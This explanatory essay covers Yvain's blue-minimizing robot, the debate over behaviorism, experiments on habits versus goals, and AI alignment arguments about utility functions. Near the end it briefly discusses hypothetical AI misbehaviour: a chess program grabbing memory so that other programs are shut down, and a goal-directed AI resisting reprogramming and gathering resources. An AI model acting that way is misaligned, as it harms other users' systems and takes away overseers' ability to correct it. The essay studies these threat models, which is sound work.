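# Yvain's "Behaviorism: Beware Anthropomorphizing Humans" and the attribution of goals to people and AI systems

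## The robot that shoots at blue: the thought experiment behind the post

Scott Alexander, who later became a psychiatrist and a widely read blogger, wrote as Yvain on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. On July 4, 2011, he published two short essays there. In *Behaviorism: Beware Anthropomorphizing Humans*, he argues that explaining what people do by their wants and feelings stops inquiry too early, and that minds carry out learned behaviors without maximizing anything. The other essay, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, illustrates that claim with a machine that seems to have a goal but, on Yvain's account, has none.

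Both essays use a contrast, drawn from economics and decision theory, between utility-maximizers and behavior-executors. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a machine whose goal is to remove blue things, the rule might be minus one for each blue object left in the world, so a world with ten of them scores −10 and a world with none scores 0. A utility-maximizer picks its actions because it expects them to lead to the outcomes its utility function ranks highest. A behavior-executor, in Yvain's term, carries out its program or learned responses without a represented goal, meaning that nothing inside it stands for the result its behavior tends to produce. People usually explain one another as utility-maximizers, or something close to it. For example, they might say that Ann took an umbrella because she believed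 it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this everyday practice of explaining actions by beliefs, wants and feelings folk psychology.

### What the robot does

The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret, and its whole program is one repeated routine. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and averages the red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the world where the blue appeared, and moves on.

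Someone watching this robot would say that it destroys blue objects, and would probably guess at a reason. Perhaps surgeons use it to destroy cancer cells dyed blue, or the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, the watcher describes the robot by its goal and calls it a blue-minimizer. The label is imprecise. As one commenter pointed out, white, fuchsia and teal also have high blue values, so a robot that checks only the blue value will shoot at those too.

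Yvain then puts the robot in a room with a gray projector that casts a hologram of a blue object five meters in front of it. When the robot's camera passes over the projector, it detects too little blue to trigger the laser. The robot fires at the hologram instead, to no effect, and does the same on every later visit. A machine whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector. Another commenter observed that even a very stupid blue-minimizer would stop shooting at something that stayed blue after the first shot.

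The second trick is a lens that inverts colors, so that yellow things look blue and blue things look yellow. The robot does nothing to stop the person who fits the lens, unless that person is wearing blue, and it doesn't correct for the lens afterwards. It shoots at yellow things instead, because they now raise the blue value above the threshold.

Finally, Yvain adds a side module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot read the robot's code, so it has to learn about itself as an outsider would, by watching what the robot does, and it concludes that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. Even after the module is taught how hologram projectors work, the robot's code still makes it fire at the hologram. When the lens goes on, the module notices that it is shooting yellow objects, feels ashamed, and wonders why it can no longer find the will to shoot blue ones.

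The robot asks for advice. Quirinus Quirrell, a villain from the Harry Potter books, tells it that robots only pretend to care about blue and really want status. The economist Robin Hanson finds two agents inside it, one against blue and one against yellow, who might agree to alternate days. Anna Salamon, another LessWrong writer, tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and must train themselves to stay focused. Yvain allows that each has part of the answer. But all three assume the robot had a goal, and he thinks that mistake began with the name "blue-minimizing robot".

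Several readers objected that the module is a strange sort of mind because it thinks but cannot control the laser. One said that if a program like this replaced their motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, they would conclude that they had lost control of their body, not that they cared about blue. Yvain replied that patients often give their own reason for the movement when a surgeon's probe moves their arm, though he cited no study. He also admitted that the robot was a metaphor for people. So in designing the module, he assumed much of what he still had to show, which is that human thoughts report on behavior more than they direct it.

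### Why a better goal does not rescue the label

A defender of the label could propose a more exact goal. Yvain considers the goal of minimizing whatever the current visual system registers as blue, except holograms. He calls this overfitting a curve, which in statistics means fitting it so closely to existing data that it predicts new data poorly. Each exception in the new goal comes from watching the program do something the old goal did not predict.

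Readers went through this process in the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. One proposed that the robot at least prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another imagined putting a blue-tinted mirror in front of the robot, which would then shoot itself and end all its future shooting. The reply was that this still fits the preference, because a destroyed robot sees no blue either. But if the camera were indestructible and the gun were not, the robot would still fire and wreck its gun, so the preference would have to be for *trying* to shoot. That fails too, because the robot would just as readily damage the part of its program that makes it try. One participant eventually agreed that no goal described the behavior.

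A sufficiently contrived utility function will always fit the robot's behavior, so the exchange does not rule one out. But such a function is no help to anyone, because nobody could have used the proposed goal to predict the shot at the mirror, as anyone who knew the short program could have.

Where, then, did the goal come from? In Yvain's telling it belonged to the Department of Homeland Security. The officials wanted certain terrorists dead, and they wrote a rule that would serve this purpose against enemies who had no projectors and no lenses. Once the rule was in the machine, the purpose stayed behind with the officials. To credit the robot with it is, he says, a confusion of levels. (A robot trained by reward would be a harder case, because nobody writes its rule by hand.)

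One commenter defended the label on practical grounds. Designers usually pick the best implementation they can manage, so the machine looks like a rather dim creature pursuing their aim, and treating it as one is an easy way to predict what it will do. That seems right for the conditions the designers had in mind, but the method fails in Yvain's cases, which all lie outside those conditions.

### The thermostat's reply

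Richard Kennaway, who had written introductions to control theory for LessWrong, raised the main objection. He wrote that saying the robot has no goal because it runs a program is like saying "look, it's made of atoms, therefore it doesn't really have a goal". Finding the mechanism behind something can show that the thing doesn't exist, as happened with kobolds, the goblins that miners once blamed for their troubles. Kennaway thought goals were like rainbows, which are still real after they have been explained.

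His positive account rests on the control system. The LessWrong Wiki's *Control theory* page describes this as a device that keeps a variable at a certain value while knowing only what the value currently is. A car's cruise control holds the speed steady and has no information about wind, slope or the weight of the car. A thermostat does the same for temperature, and the arithmetic is short. Let R be the temperature on the dial, D the temperature the room would have without heating, O the number of degrees the heater adds, and P the temperature the sensor reads. Then P = D + O. Suppose that the heater works in proportion to the error, so that O = g(R − P), where g is the strength of the response. Putting the two together gives

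P = (gR + D) / (1 + g).

With the dial at 20 degrees and g at 99, an unheated temperature of 10 degrees gives a reading of 19.9. If the unheated temperature drops to 5, the reading falls only to 19.85. In Kennaway's terms, the thermostat has a goal in the sense that it keeps the reading nearly constant when the temperature outside changes.

He thought the robot fits the same scheme. The controlled variable is the number of blue objects, the reference value is zero, and firing the laser reduces the error. Laser-proof blue objects are a disturbance that the robot cannot overcome, and asking whether it is still a control system when it meets them is like asking whether a table with a broken leg is still a table. The designers also have a goal, which is different from the robot's.

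Yvain answered that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects. It looked to him like plain stimulus and response, in which the robot sees blue and fires its laser. Kennaway replied that a thermostat taken off the wall looks the same, because all it does there is flip a switch at a certain temperature. In its room, however, it produces effects that a stimulus-response account gets wrong. For example, a candle next to the sensor makes the rest of the room go cold, even though a candle gives off heat. On this view, a device is a control system because of the feedback loop that runs through its surroundings. The robot has such a loop only where shooting a blue object removes that object.

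Yvain's better argument was about prediction. He imagined a robot that really has the goal of killing terrorists, and a hacker who tries to reprogram it to make automobiles. The robot would do whatever it could to stop the hacker, because a robot that makes automobiles leaves more terrorists alive. The blue-shooting robot would not try to stop a hacker or someone with a lens. Because the two descriptions predict different behavior, it is a mistake to call one a reduction of the other. To those who said that the robot wants only to *see* less blue, Yvain replied that such a robot would shoot its own camera and then sit still until someone turned it off.

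Resistance to reprogramming is a demanding test for having a goal, because a system can pass it only if it can represent itself, foresee its own future behavior and object to the change. A system could pursue one result by many routes without having any picture of itself. Kennaway complained that this reflective notion of a goal was too large and fuzzy for a science to start from. Yvain conceded that the robot has goals in the control-theory sense, but restated his thesis that those goals are not reflective and do not hold across contexts. Much of the disagreement was over the word "goal", but there is a real difference between keeping a variable steady by one fixed means and finding new means when the old one stops working.

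Yvain returned to the subject six years later on his blog, Slate Star Codex. His *Book Review* (2017) discusses *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, in which the engineer William Powers explains the whole mind as a hierarchy of control systems. A driver's system for avoiding accidents sets the distance that a lower system keeps from the car ahead, and that lower system sets the tension in the leg. Yvain found this persuasive for movement but doubted it at higher levels. Suppose Lenin is controlling for communism. If someone hides his pen and paper, he should make up for the lost pamphlets with some other communist activity. But if he does not, the theorist can always say that he was controlling for social status all along. Anyone who tests for a goal by blocking the usual means can make the same excuse, because a failure to compensate may show only that the tester named the wrong goal.

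### Steering, and a robot that plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, offered a less demanding test than resistance to hackers. He wrote that the robot is not a consequentialist, meaning that it has no model of the world for predicting the results of its choices, and that it does not seem to "steer the universe any particular place, across changes of context". The second point matches the usual sense of *goal-directed*, which describes behavior that keeps aiming at one result when the circumstances and the available means change. If the robot learned to destroy projectors and correct for lenses, as another commenter put it, then saying that it wants less blue would explain something.

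A system can pass one half of the test and fail the other. A thermostat has no model of anything, but it still keeps its room at 20 degrees through a cold night or with a window open. If someone packs its sensor in ice, it will overheat the room, which is the same problem the robot has with the lens. Steering seems to be a matter of degree, depending on how many changes a system can correct for before it stops reaching its target.

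Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had also written that the robot is not a consequentialist. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a regular on the forum, agreed with Nesov and then described a robot that fails in the opposite way. This robot plans, using a model of the world as a flat grid of colored cells, and it predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn some other color. Its utility function counts every blue cell as a loss. By the definitions above it is a utility-maximizer, and it behaves just like Yvain's robot. In the hologram room it expects its shot to change the cell's color, fires, sees blue again and expects the next shot to work, because it can't revise its prediction. It has no reason to shoot the projector, which is gray.

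An observer in that room could not tell the two machines apart. This weakens Yvain's argument from prediction, because a planner with a goal behaves differently from a bare program only when its model of the world is good enough. Wei Dai asked what this robot wants, given that the world is not a flat grid of colored cells.

One reader answered that the robot wants whatever leaves the fewest blue cells in its current model, and that this probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world. Another pointed out that tampering with the camera would serve the robot as well as shooting, unless the utility function requires the grid to match reality. A third thought that the robot cares about a grid world, and that our world does not exist for it in the relevant sense.

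The user steven0461 asked why anyone should mind, since the robot doesn't. People do wonder what they really want, but they have extra machinery for the question, and we can ask them. If steven0461 learned that the world was nothing like they had supposed, they would reply, "I would like to defer to a smarter version of me". That reply helps only if the part of a person that answers has some influence over the part that acts. Another commenter imagined a robot that gives much the same reply, asking for a version of itself that is smarter and nicer to strangers, and then goes back to shooting at blue.

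## The post's argument that people have fewer goals than they seem to

Yvain's title comes from a joke about B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviorist. Behaviorists were psychologists who explained what people and animals do by events in their surroundings and what they had learned, rather than by thoughts or feelings. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser supposedly asked Skinner, after hearing him out, "You think we shouldn't anthropomorphize people?" One LessWrong reader doubted that the exchange happened.

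Eliezer Yudkowsky opened a 2008 attack on behaviorism with the same joke. He imagined an experimenter's accomplice who punches someone in the nose. A behaviorist can explain the victim's return punch as a conditioned response. But if the victim cannot use their hands, anyone who knows the victim is angry will expect a kick, a bite or, two months later, a phone call that brings the accomplice's wife and girlfriend to the same hotel. The conditioned-response explanation predicts none of these. Yudkowsky admitted anger is an odd hypothesis, because we predict what angry people will do by using our own brains as a model and could not write a program that does the same. He still thought it silly to conclude that anger does not exist.

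In *Behaviorism*, Yvain defends the school against this picture. He grants that its founder, John Watson, dismissed mental states, but notes that Watson started work thirty years before the first computer, when information processing still seemed like magic. Skinner accepted thoughts and feelings as "mental behavior" and tried to explain them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Behaviorism* supports this reading of Skinner, reporting that his objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant". He considered thinking a behavior, so explaining an action by a thought meant explaining one behavior by another and leaving the second unexplained.

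### Whether mental words stop inquiry

Yvain compares everyday explanations of people with the idea that it snows only in winter because snow prefers cold weather. Someone who accepts that explanation has no reason to study clouds. He thinks "she has an overly emotional personality" discourages further study in psychology in the same way, and he praises the behaviorists for giving up words like *want*, *feel* and *decide*.

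Yvain's example is Wanda, who runs away from a wasp. Most people would say she felt scared. Yvain prefers to say that her earlier encounters with wasps were "negatively reinforced", which is not how textbooks use the term. Negative reinforcement makes a behavior more frequent by removing something unpleasant. The reinforced behavior here is running, because it takes Wanda away from the wasp. A sting would be a punishment for whatever she was doing when it happened.

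With that correction, Yvain's explanation tells us where to look for the cause, and it suggests that a person with no such history might stay put. But the fear explanation is also informative, unlike the one about snow, because it predicts that Wanda will also shut the window and keep the jam indoors, even if she has never done either before. Yudkowsky makes the same point about revenge. The two explanations are compatible, since stings may have made her afraid and fear may have made her run. Skinner's charge of circularity works against the "emotional personality", because the only evidence for it is the behavior it is supposed to explain, but not against a fear that has causes and effects of its own. Other behaviorists, including Edward Tolman and Clark Hull, also disagreed with much of what Skinner said about inner explanations.

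The ban on mental words is also hard to keep. Suppose a behaviorist replaces "she believes she has a dental appointment at two" with "she arrives at the dentist at two." She will arrive only if she wants to keep the appointment, so the behaviorist has to add *want*, another mental word, to the description.

### What Wanda can know about herself

If Wanda protested that she ran because she felt scared, Yvain would not pay much attention. He thinks she has privileged access to some of the output of the process behind her behavior, but not to the process itself.

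He offers no experiments for this, but it is plausible, since nobody can tell by introspection how they recognize a face. However, he can set Wanda's answer aside only if the feeling also played no part in making her run, and that doesn't follow. The output of one process can be the input to another. For example, a car's engine produces its speed, which the cruise control then uses to set the throttle. If fear works like that, Wanda is right about why she ran, even though she can't say how her brain produced the fear.

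### Reinforcement as a small evolution

The claim about behavior-executors rests on an analogy with evolution. In *Selection by consequences*, Skinner (1984) described learning by reinforcement as a second kind of selection, in which the events that follow a new response can strengthen it. Natural selection fits a species to conditions like those its ancestors met, while learning lets an individual acquire behavior for new conditions.

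Yvain adds that evolution can design claws and eyes but is too slow to teach behaviors like citing sources correctly. So evolution produced a faster version of itself, in which behaviors spread or die out within one mind according to their consequences. On this account, a mind is an ecosystem of competing behaviors, some of which are thoughts. Organisms are adaptation-executors, meaning that they carry out the traits that helped their ancestors breed rather than aim to have many descendants. Yvain concludes that minds are likewise behavior-executors, not utility-maximizers.

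The analogy supports a weaker conclusion, that a mind shaped by reinforcement need not aim at reinforcement, just as an animal need not aim at spreading its genes. The mind may still aim at something else. Reinforcement could produce planning as well as reflexes, because a habit of working out the consequences of several actions and picking the best leads to reward.

Even if Yvain is right that minds do not maximize utility, folk psychology does not require them to. To say that Ann took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry, we only need to attribute one belief and one want to her, without assigning a number to every possible outcome. A commenter on one of Yvain's later posts drew the natural lesson that if people fail a definition of "having goals" borrowed from utility theory, we can discard the definition.

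### Cookies, astronauts and burning buildings

Two more posts that July made the claim more precise. In one, Yvain answered Robin Hanson, who had argued that people should seek a fair compromise between their conscious and unconscious interests. Yvain thought the unconscious was no more able to bargain than a tornado. He imagined being on a diet and feeling an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. If there were instead a red button that would teleport a cookie from the store to his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would happily press a green button that removed the urge, even though he would then eat fewer cookies.

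Little Timmy, by contrast, wants to be an astronaut. He would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that took the wish away. If someone distracted him until he missed the applications for astronaut school, he would be angry later. Yvain therefore allows that goals people endorse behave "to some degree as genuine preferences". This is a large concession after his unqualified claim about minds earlier in the month, but he limits it by pointing to people who believe that helping others matters most yet give far less than half their income to charity. The line between urges and goals is also blurred. One reader's wish to browse a website felt alien before a job interview and fine afterwards, probably because it had conflicted with another goal.

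*Secrets of the eliminati* extends the argument from urges to preferences in general. People who do not believe in souls can try to reduce preferences to smaller parts, such as neurons, or they can stop talking about preferences. Those who stop are eliminativists, who hold that some everyday mental terms refer to nothing that a finished science of the mind would include. Yvain leans toward eliminativism about preferences. If he eats dinner at six every day, he can say that he prefers to eat at six, but he thinks the preference only summarizes his behavior and does not cause it.

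Yvain's main example is cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Its supporters sometimes argue that anyone who would run out of a burning building wants to avoid death, and so violates their own preferences by not signing up. Yvain reverses this argument to say that someone who wouldn't sign up can't fear death very much, and so has little reason to run from the fire. Both arguments assume that people have a single value for death that they use in every decision. He finds it more accurate to say that a fire makes people flee, but the thought of old age doesn't make them buy cryonics.

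But a single value can produce both choices, as a commenter showed. Let V be the value of a longer life, p the probability that an action secures it, and C the cost of the action. The expected utility of acting is then

pV − C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 100. Running from the fire, with p at 0.99 and C at 1, scores 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98. Signing up for cryonics, with p at 0.02 and C at 5, scores 0.02 × 100 − 5 = −3. Someone with a strong and constant wish to live could therefore run from the fire and decline cryonics.

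Yvain's example of the haunted house is harder to answer. A man tells the Skeptics Association that there are no ghosts, and at midnight he runs from a creaking staircase. No single degree of belief in ghosts fits both, but two separately reinforced responses do. (One reader would have run precisely because a nonexistent ghost could not have made the noise.)

Yvain would reserve the word *preference* for "tendencies currently in reflective equilibrium", which seems to mean those that remain after a person has compared them with one another and settled the conflicts. He adds that people who want to be consistent may change their behavior to match their opinion about death. This undercuts the example of the dinners, because if a woman decides that she fears death and signs up for cryonics as a result, her view of her own preference has caused an action and does more than summarize her past.

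### Goals as a way to predict

Yvain admits that attributing goals often helps people predict behavior. Even if he understood the code of his computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization IV*, he could not work out its next move by hand. But if he assumes that it wants to win, he can predict that it will attack an undefended city on the border and build pikemen against his mounted troops. Similarly, people in 2011 did not need to know anything about President Barack Obama's neurons to predict that he would not drop a nuclear bomb on Toronto the next day. Yvain thinks people have to simplify in this way, but that it misleads them when they forget they are simplifying.

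A commenter recognized the intentional stance here, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Unlike Yvain, Dennett holds that a system we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and goals, because there is nothing more to having them. On his view, calling Yvain's robot a blue-minimizer is a mistake mainly because it leads to wrong predictions, and much less because the robot has no line of code for that goal.

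Several readers of *Secrets of the eliminati* took a similar position. One compared a preference to a red pixel in a compressed image, which exists even though no single bit in the file encodes it. Another said that a high-level abstraction is real if its predictions often come true, and asked eliminativists to "show me the model" that does better.

That is a fair demand, and Yvain did not meet it. In the comments on his first post, a defender of behaviorism claimed that its models of choice account for about 95 percent of the variation in experiments. An opponent replied that experimenters get such results by controlling the conditions, and that nobody can predict what a person will write when asked for an original story. Folk psychology can't predict the story either, but it predicts what people do on an ordinary day at the office far better than any behaviorist model the defender named.

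### Habits and goals in the laboratory

An experiment called outcome devaluation comes close to testing Yvain's distinction. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with nausea, and return the rat to the lever. They deliver no food during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. If it presses less, it was pressing to get the food. If it presses as before, psychologists call the behavior a habit.

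*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after long training. Reinforcement therefore produces goal-directed behavior first, and habits only after a lot of repetition. This is a problem for an argument that infers from reinforcement alone that minds have no goals.

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the same shift in people in 2009. Their 31 participants saw patterns on a screen and pressed one key to earn M&Ms and another to earn Fritos. Sixteen trained for one day, and the other 15 trained for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. When tested afterward, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

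De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments that tried to produce habits through extra training, and all five failed. In one, 74 students practiced pressing a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist, with either 2 or 33 trials for each signal, and then the experimenters disconnected one of the electrodes. Another used a loud noise, and a third compared responses that 43 people had practiced for one day or for three. The last two repeated the snack study, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the group that trained for three days pressed the keys an average of 8,642 times during training, compared with 1,897 times for the group that trained for one day. The three-day group's pressing for the unwanted snack still fell by 0.40 presses a second, compared with 0.24 for the one-day group.

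Two later replications, led by Pool and by Gera, also found that extra training made no difference. But most of their participants hardly changed their pressing after the meal, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. Their own participants instead earned gold bars and diamonds, both worth cash, until they read that one of the two would now reduce their payment. Of 107 people, 71 clearly cut back on the costly key, and most of the other 36 cut back a little. This weaker response was less common after three days of training (12 of 52 people) than after one (24 of 55).

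These participants changed their behavior after reading one sentence, before they had experienced any bad consequence of pressing. A store of reinforced responses would not produce that change unless it included some way of using what a person knows about consequences, and it would then contain something like a goal.

Recent results are mixed. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) had people swipe for gold and silver coins, then made one coin worthless. Of the 108 healthy participants in their main group, 55 clearly favored the coin that kept its value and 53 did not. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation here because the researchers first let people choose freely between the coins and excluded those who chose badly. The researchers could predict a person's group with about 63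 percent accuracy from activity during training in the left posterior putamen, a brain region associated with habits. However, people who could say which swipe earned which coin were more likely to favor the coin that kept its value, so some of the apparent habits may have come from not knowing which swipe to avoid.

Habits are easier to detect when people have to respond quickly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, heavily trained participants leaned toward the practiced response when they answered within about a second, but the bias had largely disappeared by two and a half to three seconds. Short laboratory training may also be a poor model of everyday life. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form and depend heavily on familiar surroundings. In *The degraded contingency test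 fails to detect habit induction in humans*, a different test, which weakens the connection between an action and its reward, did no better at detecting habits after three days of training. So people probably do some things out of habit rather than to reach a goal, as Yvain argues, especially when rushed, but with a few seconds to think they usually act on what they currently want. These experiments involve snacks and coins, so they don't show whether anyone has a single settled preference about death.

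### A planner among the instincts

Luke Muehlhauser, another LessWrong writer, surveyed the neuroscience of motivation for the forum in August 2011. In January 2012 he asked whether people might have a utility function after all, hidden among three systems in the brain that assign values to actions. One consists of inborn reactions, another stores how rewarding actions have been before, and the third predicts consequences with a model of the world. People's choices would look inconsistent because all three systems contribute to them. Muehlhauser suggested that we might, on reflection, reject the inborn reactions and the records of past rewards in favor of the predictions, which look more like the output of a utility function.

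Alexander later gave a similar account in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The first organisms evolved fixed behaviors, such as growing toward light. Later, animals evolved drives like hunger and had to find their own ways to satisfy them. Alexander figured out for himself, for example, that he could open his fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. This is hard to reconcile with the cookie and the red button, since hunger here leads him to seek food that he can't see.

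Alexander suggests that the "I" who exerts willpower may be the part of the mind that makes long-term plans and competes with lower-level instincts. Which side wins depends partly on fixed rules and partly on which has been better at earning reinforcement in the past. In this account, reinforcement also trains the planner, a point his 2011 argument left out. He says he doesn't know how true this story is, but he suggests that training might give an AI reflexes first and a planning part only later. The planner would start out worse than the reflexes at most tasks, and until it improved, the AI could suffer from weakness of will, as people do.

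## Whether a utility function can be read off any behavior

Yvain used the robot to make a point about people, but readers soon applied it to AI. LessWrong lists more than fifty later posts and comments that link to *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, named the robot in the title of a 2021 post. In May 2023, Rob Bensinger linked to it from a long argument for expecting catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Machines with no goals, if there are any, may be safe in a way that utility-maximizers are not. But if every machine has a utility function, whatever is true of utility-maximizers is true of all machines.

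### Tax software and a chess program

In 2011, one reader of Yvain's post concluded that TurboTax, a program for preparing American tax returns, will not take over the world, because it has no general goal of maximizing the number of completed forms. The reader wrote that even rather sophisticated programs lack such goals, so only an AI with "a true goal function" would be dangerous.

Another reader answered that a program without a goal may have a part that optimizes, meaning it searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. Someone could see that a paperclip factory's software has no plan to fill the world with paperclips, yet miss a component that is optimizing for something else. A third reader said that translation software could surely get more accurate without acquiring goals, and might reach near-human accuracy in a few years without major breakthroughs elsewhere in AI. The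 reply was that translators are safe only because no part of them is intelligent. Translation did improve, along with other areas of AI. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, is also the basis of today's chatbots and AI agents.

A later commenter described how a chess program could harm other software without having any goal about that software. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, searches a tree of possible moves, guided by a neural network trained to predict the winner. A large tree uses a lot of memory, and when a computer runs out, its operating system may shut down other programs to free some. Suppose the programmer forgot to limit the search. If AlphaZero expands its tree quickly at the start of a game, the operating system shuts down the other programs, and AlphaZero has more memory and plays better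 from then on. Training would then reinforce this way of searching.

The case is hypothetical, but it shows what is wrong with the argument about tax software. The chess program would get rid of the other programs even though nothing in it represents them or the aim of getting rid of them. So a program can be unsafe even if its code contains no such goal.

### The same moves with different goals

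A commenter on *Secrets of the eliminati* asked whether goals can be deduced from behavior alone. Someone who doesn't know what counts as winning might watch people play Connect Four, in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid. If they saw enough games to know what a perfect player does in every position, could they work out that the aim is to get four discs in a row?

One reader proposed listing all possible goals from the simplest to the most complex and checking which of them would produce the observed play. That would take far too long for anything complicated, but it could work for a simple game. Others doubted that it would work for people, who rarely play perfectly. Another reader pointed out that games always end when someone gets four in a row, which reveals the ending condition, but left others to work out whether that player has won or lost.

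Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2017 that behavior alone cannot determine what goal an agent has. They divided an explanation of behavior into a goal and a planner, a rule that turns goals into actions. A perfectly rational planner produces the action that best serves the goal, while other planners produce various kinds of mistakes. For any behavior and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behavior.

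Take a Connect Four player, Mia, who completes a row of four whenever she can. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of completing four | Value of any other move | How Mia chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She picks the move with the highest value |
| −1 | 0 | She picks the move with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | She completes four whatever its value |

In the top row, Mia wants to win and plays well. In the middle row, she wants to avoid four in a row and gets every decision exactly wrong. In the bottom row, she wants nothing and follows a rule, like Yvain's robot. More observation would not distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same move in every position.

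Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, is not enough to find the true one. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. Turning the top row into the middle one takes only two changes of sign, which add almost nothing to the length. The bottom row needs only the rule for Mia's moves and a goal of zero. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because any explanation that predicts all her moves contains enough information to produce the rule. The true explanation of a person's behavior also has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make, so it may well be longer than the absurd ones.

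This matters for Yvain's examples about people. A dieter who eats a cookie may want the cookie, or may want to be thin and have failed. To choose between these explanations, we have to assume something about what counts as a mistake, for instance that someone who regrets an action did not really want to do it. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and mostly agree on them, which is probably why the problem is hard to notice in daily life.

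One of the 2011 commenters suggested that a single move might be enough to reveal the goal if we could inspect in detail the reasons that went into it, not just the behavior. This is more promising for a computer program than for a person, although someone still has to decide which parts of the program count as its reasons.

### A utility function for every program

Some writers on AI thought they could infer something about a very intelligent machine's goals without observing it. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, and end up where they began but three cents poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, because an apple would need a higher utility than itself.

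Coherence arguments generalize from cases like this to the claim that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another available to it. An AI much smarter than us should not make such errors, or at least none that we could notice, because it would notice them too, so we should expect it to look like a utility-maximizer. Many people also think utility-maximizers are dangerous, since a machine that pursues even a slightly wrong goal with great skill could do enormous damage.

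Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this reasoning in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He accepted that a superintelligent AI would look like a utility-maximizer, but only because everything does. Take any program, and let h be the complete history of what has happened so far and a the next action. Now define

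U(h, a) = 1 if the program takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The program earns one point at every step, and nothing can earn more.

Yvain's robot passes this test. When the hologram comes into view, firing at it scores 1 and destroying the gray projector scores 0. After someone fits the color-inverting lens, shooting yellow things scores 1 and shooting blue things scores 0. Over ten steps the robot scores ten points, the maximum, so by this measure it never fails at anything.

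There is one complication, which a co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out to Shah. Suppose that the robot meets the blue-tinted mirror at step three of ten. Its program makes it fire and destroy itself, so it ends with three points. A robot that broke the program once, by holding its fire, would lose a point at step three but could collect seven more afterward, for a total of nine. The function now favors the wrong behavior. The repair is to give zero for every step after the first departure from the program. The robot that holds its fire then gets two points, and the one that shoots itself wins with three. (Shah had assumed that the agent goes on forever, in which case he thought either version works.)

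Yvain anticipated much of this when he compared giving the robot a more elaborate goal to overfitting a curve. Shah's function is the extreme case, because it in effect has a separate entry for every possible history, and nobody can write it down without already having the robot's program. If maximizing means only that some utility function fits the behavior, Yvain's statement that the robot "is not maximizing or minimizing anything" is too strong. The statement is still true in the sense that matters to him, because the robot does not choose its shots by consulting such a function.

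Shah's own examples are even less purposeful than the robot. One is a machine that constantly twitches, another always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, and a third follows a randomly generated list of actions. All of them maximize some utility function, and nobody can exploit them the way the penny trader exploits the fruit lover. They do not seem to prefer anything, so it is hard to see what they could lose.

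Shah argued that a machine could contain a model of the world good enough to predict what each action would bring about and still twitch, because the model has no influence on what it does. He was replying to the possible objection that the coherence argument was about intelligent machines, not stupid ones like these. He agreed that nobody would build a machine with an unused model, but the argument was supposed to work without assumptions about what people would build.

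The theorem behind many of these arguments, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is also less informative than it sounds. It shows that choices among gambles fit a utility function if they meet four conditions. Shah thinks of it as a way to describe choices briefly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, but if the choices are consistent, a ranking of the ten outcomes gives the choice for every pair. Gambles over those outcomes allow infinitely many choices, and ten numbers still describe them all. The theorem puts no limit on which outcome gets which number.

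Whether a utility function can be read off any behavior depends largely on what counts as an outcome. Paying to go round in a circle seems like a loss if outcomes are states of the world at one moment, but if they are whole histories, a person can simply like the trip. As Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, later put it, the airline that sells you a flight to Paris and another one home has not tricked you out of your money. Restricting utility functions to states at one moment would rule out Shah's construction, but also ordinary wishes, such as wanting to play a song all the way through.

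This affects the argument that slightly wrong goals lead to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and someone mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the resulting harm is minor. Errors become catastrophic when a machine pursues a wrong general goal across many situations. Likewise, the prediction that advanced AI will gather resources and resist changes to its program depends on the assumption that the AI has goals.

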